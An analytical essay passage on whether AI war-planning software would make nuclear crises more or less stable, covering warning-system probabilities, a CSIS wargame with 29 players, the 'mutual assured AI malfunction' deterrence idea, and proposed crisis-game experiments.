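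Davis also gives reasons for optimism. Political leaders are seldom overawed by technical military calculations, they often seek a range of advice, and they badly want to avoid the destruction of even a small part of their country. He is less sure these habits would survive the stress of a nuclear crisis. He also worries that leaders might delegate decisions to commanders who see their job as completing a mission.

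### What a frightened rival does

Reports that a planning program exists may be enough to change how a rival interprets a warning, even if the rival has never seen the program work. Suppose that, on any day of a crisis, a warning system has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a false alarm and would detect 99% of real attacks. If a leader thinks the chance of an attack that day is also one in 1,000, an alarm appears about 50% likely to be real. If reports about the enemy's software raise the leader's estimate to one in 100, the same alarm appears 91% likely to be real. A leader who needed to be 86% certain before firing would hold back in the first case and fire in the second, although nothing about the enemy or the alarm had changed.

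The rival can also adopt launch on warning, or give local commanders authority to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Both steps make retaliation more likely after a real attack, but they also raise the risk of a war that nobody ordered. Davis adds that a policy of launching under attack can create pressure to strike first. In a crisis, officials may doubt that they could detect an attack, decide and fire in time, and conclude that they have to launch before one begins.

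Other protective steps, such as sending submarines to sea or moving launchers out of their garrisons, carry less risk because they make the weapons harder to destroy without requiring anyone to fire them sooner. The RAND memoir argues that raising alert levels early in a crisis can be stabilising because it reduces what either side gains by going first, although many people think it makes war more likely. Kent's calculation does not cover the possibility that the enemy mistakes the movement for preparations to attack. He preferred forces that are always hard to destroy, since they need no special orders in a crisis.

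Horowitz argues that whether countries adopt the riskiest uses of AI will depend on how secure they feel. A government that trusts its second-strike force has little reason to hand urgent decisions to an unreliable machine, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders within minutes may accept the danger. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could find automation more tempting than the United States does. He thinks autocrats also have another motive, because automation would make them less dependent on soldiers who might disobey.

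If Horowitz is right, the most harmful effect of one country's planning software could be on another country's command system. He acknowledges that the countries most likely to automate are also the least likely to accept limits on automation, and that there is too little evidence to test any of this. He expects the risk to be greatest early on, because in his model people trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and eventually about the right amount.

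### A crisis game with 29 players

The most direct experiment on these fears found less panic than many writers had predicted. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised a fictional nuclear power, Green, in a crisis with another, Purple, over one of Green's allies. Both countries had second-strike forces. Unknown to the players, Purple's moves followed a script that became steadily more violent.

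The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. Both received the same briefing, except that only one group learned how Purple's AI compared with Green's. In the first round, the players chose three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy or in how forceful their responses were. Their ratings of the risk of nuclear escalation in later rounds did not differ significantly either. Both groups looked for diplomatic ways out and wanted more intelligence.

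One difference did appear in the third round, after Purple had launched widespread conventional attacks. Players who did not know the level of Purple's AI retaliated harder with conventional weapons than those who did, and some argued for "escalating to de-escalate". The difference in retaliation was statistically significant, but the study reports at least six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive.

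The findings of no difference are also weak evidence. With about 15 people in each group, an experiment could reliably detect an increase from 10% to 60% in the share who choose a violent option, but would usually miss one from 10% to 20%. CSIS acknowledges that the study needs more players, more non-Americans and more levels of AI capability.

The games also left out the most worrying situations. No player had a program that recommended a strike, and no player heard that Purple's AI could find Green's submarines. The result is therefore weak evidence about false confidence. It suggests only that uncertainty about a rival's AI does not, by itself, make experienced people panic.

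### Attacking the AI project instead

A country that fears a rival's future software might attack the software project long before any nuclear crisis. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, the company working on the Pentagon's Thunderforge project. They expect a state to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI. The state might begin with spies and cyberattacks, then bomb the rival's data centres if these failed.

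They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* and think it could discourage countries from racing for dominance, since each would expect the others to sabotage its attempt. The theory applies best to enormous projects that other countries can see. A planning program might be far smaller, since Ataraxos was cheap to train and the Pentagon wants software that runs on a workstation. A rival could hardly find and destroy every such computer, so sabotage would not remove its fear.

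The threat of sabotage also creates a new incentive to act early. In Kent's calculation, waiting is dangerous because the enemy may be about to attack, but in a race for AI it is dangerous even if the enemy has no current plans to attack, because the enemy may become much stronger next year. A government that believed this might bomb a data centre in peacetime, and its victim might see the attack as the start of a larger war. After a cyberattack, the victim might not know whether the intruder wanted to sabotage an AI project or disable the victim's nuclear command network.

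### When planning tools make war less likely

Planning tools can also show leaders that an attack would fail. In the early 1960s the Pentagon asked Kent to study every way of limiting the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack, from missile defences to fallout shelters. According to Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense*, the study concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, at lower cost. American policy then shifted towards protecting the country's ability to retaliate.

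Software could make this kind of study faster and more thorough. If a program simulates a million disarming strikes and all of them leave dozens of enemy warheads, a president has a strong argument against an ambitious general. Davis thought it would be valuable to remind leaders constantly that even a first strike could not save their country, because the supposed disadvantage of striking second would then matter much less to them. He also proposed preparing displays of information in advance to counter dangerous ideas as they arose.

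A country can use the same software to find weaknesses in its own forces. RAND looked for such weaknesses in its studies of bomber bases in the 1950s, with mixed results, because the remedy of faster take-offs created the risk of accidental war. Changing patrol routes or adding decoys avoids that risk. Horowitz adds that AI that recognises a missile launch sooner could give leaders extra minutes to think, and perhaps to identify a false alarm.

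Schelling's analysis implies that a richer country may gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, because an enemy with better warning is less likely to attack by mistake. By the same reasoning, it may benefit from visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise.

These benefits depend on who finds a weakness first and what they do with it. A program that can find a gap in its owner's submarine patrols can probably find one in a rival's, and the rival cannot fix a gap it doesn't know about. Leaders may also ignore results they dislike. When Kent showed an official in the American missile-defence programme a chart of stability at different levels of defence, the official said, "This is where we want to be," and pointed near the least stable point.

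### Evidence that could settle the matter

The arguments for danger and for stability lead to different predictions, and larger crisis games could test several of them. Researchers could randomly give some teams no planning program, some a program that reports its uncertainty accurately, and others a program that overstates its certainty. They could also tell a random half of the teams in each group that the rival has better software. To detect an increase from 10% to 20% in the share of teams that strike first, they would need about 200 teams in each group they compared.

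The most useful measurements would come before any attack. Organisers could ask each team how likely it thinks an enemy strike is, and how certain it would have to be before striking first. If an overconfident program lowers the certainty a team requires, the cause is false confidence. If news of a rival's software makes a team think an enemy strike is more likely, the cause is fear. If the stabilising case is right, teams with an honest program should require more certainty than teams with no program. They should also respond to weaknesses in their own forces by hiding or moving weapons, and should avoid launch on warning.

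Games cannot reproduce the fear of real nuclear war, so researchers would also need evidence from governments. If Horowitz is right, countries with vulnerable nuclear forces should automate warning and launch decisions earlier than countries with secure ones. Old records could also show how often governments that discovered a weakness repaired it, and how often they adopted a more hurried launch procedure. Governments keep recent records secret, but historians have increasing access to those from the early Cold War.
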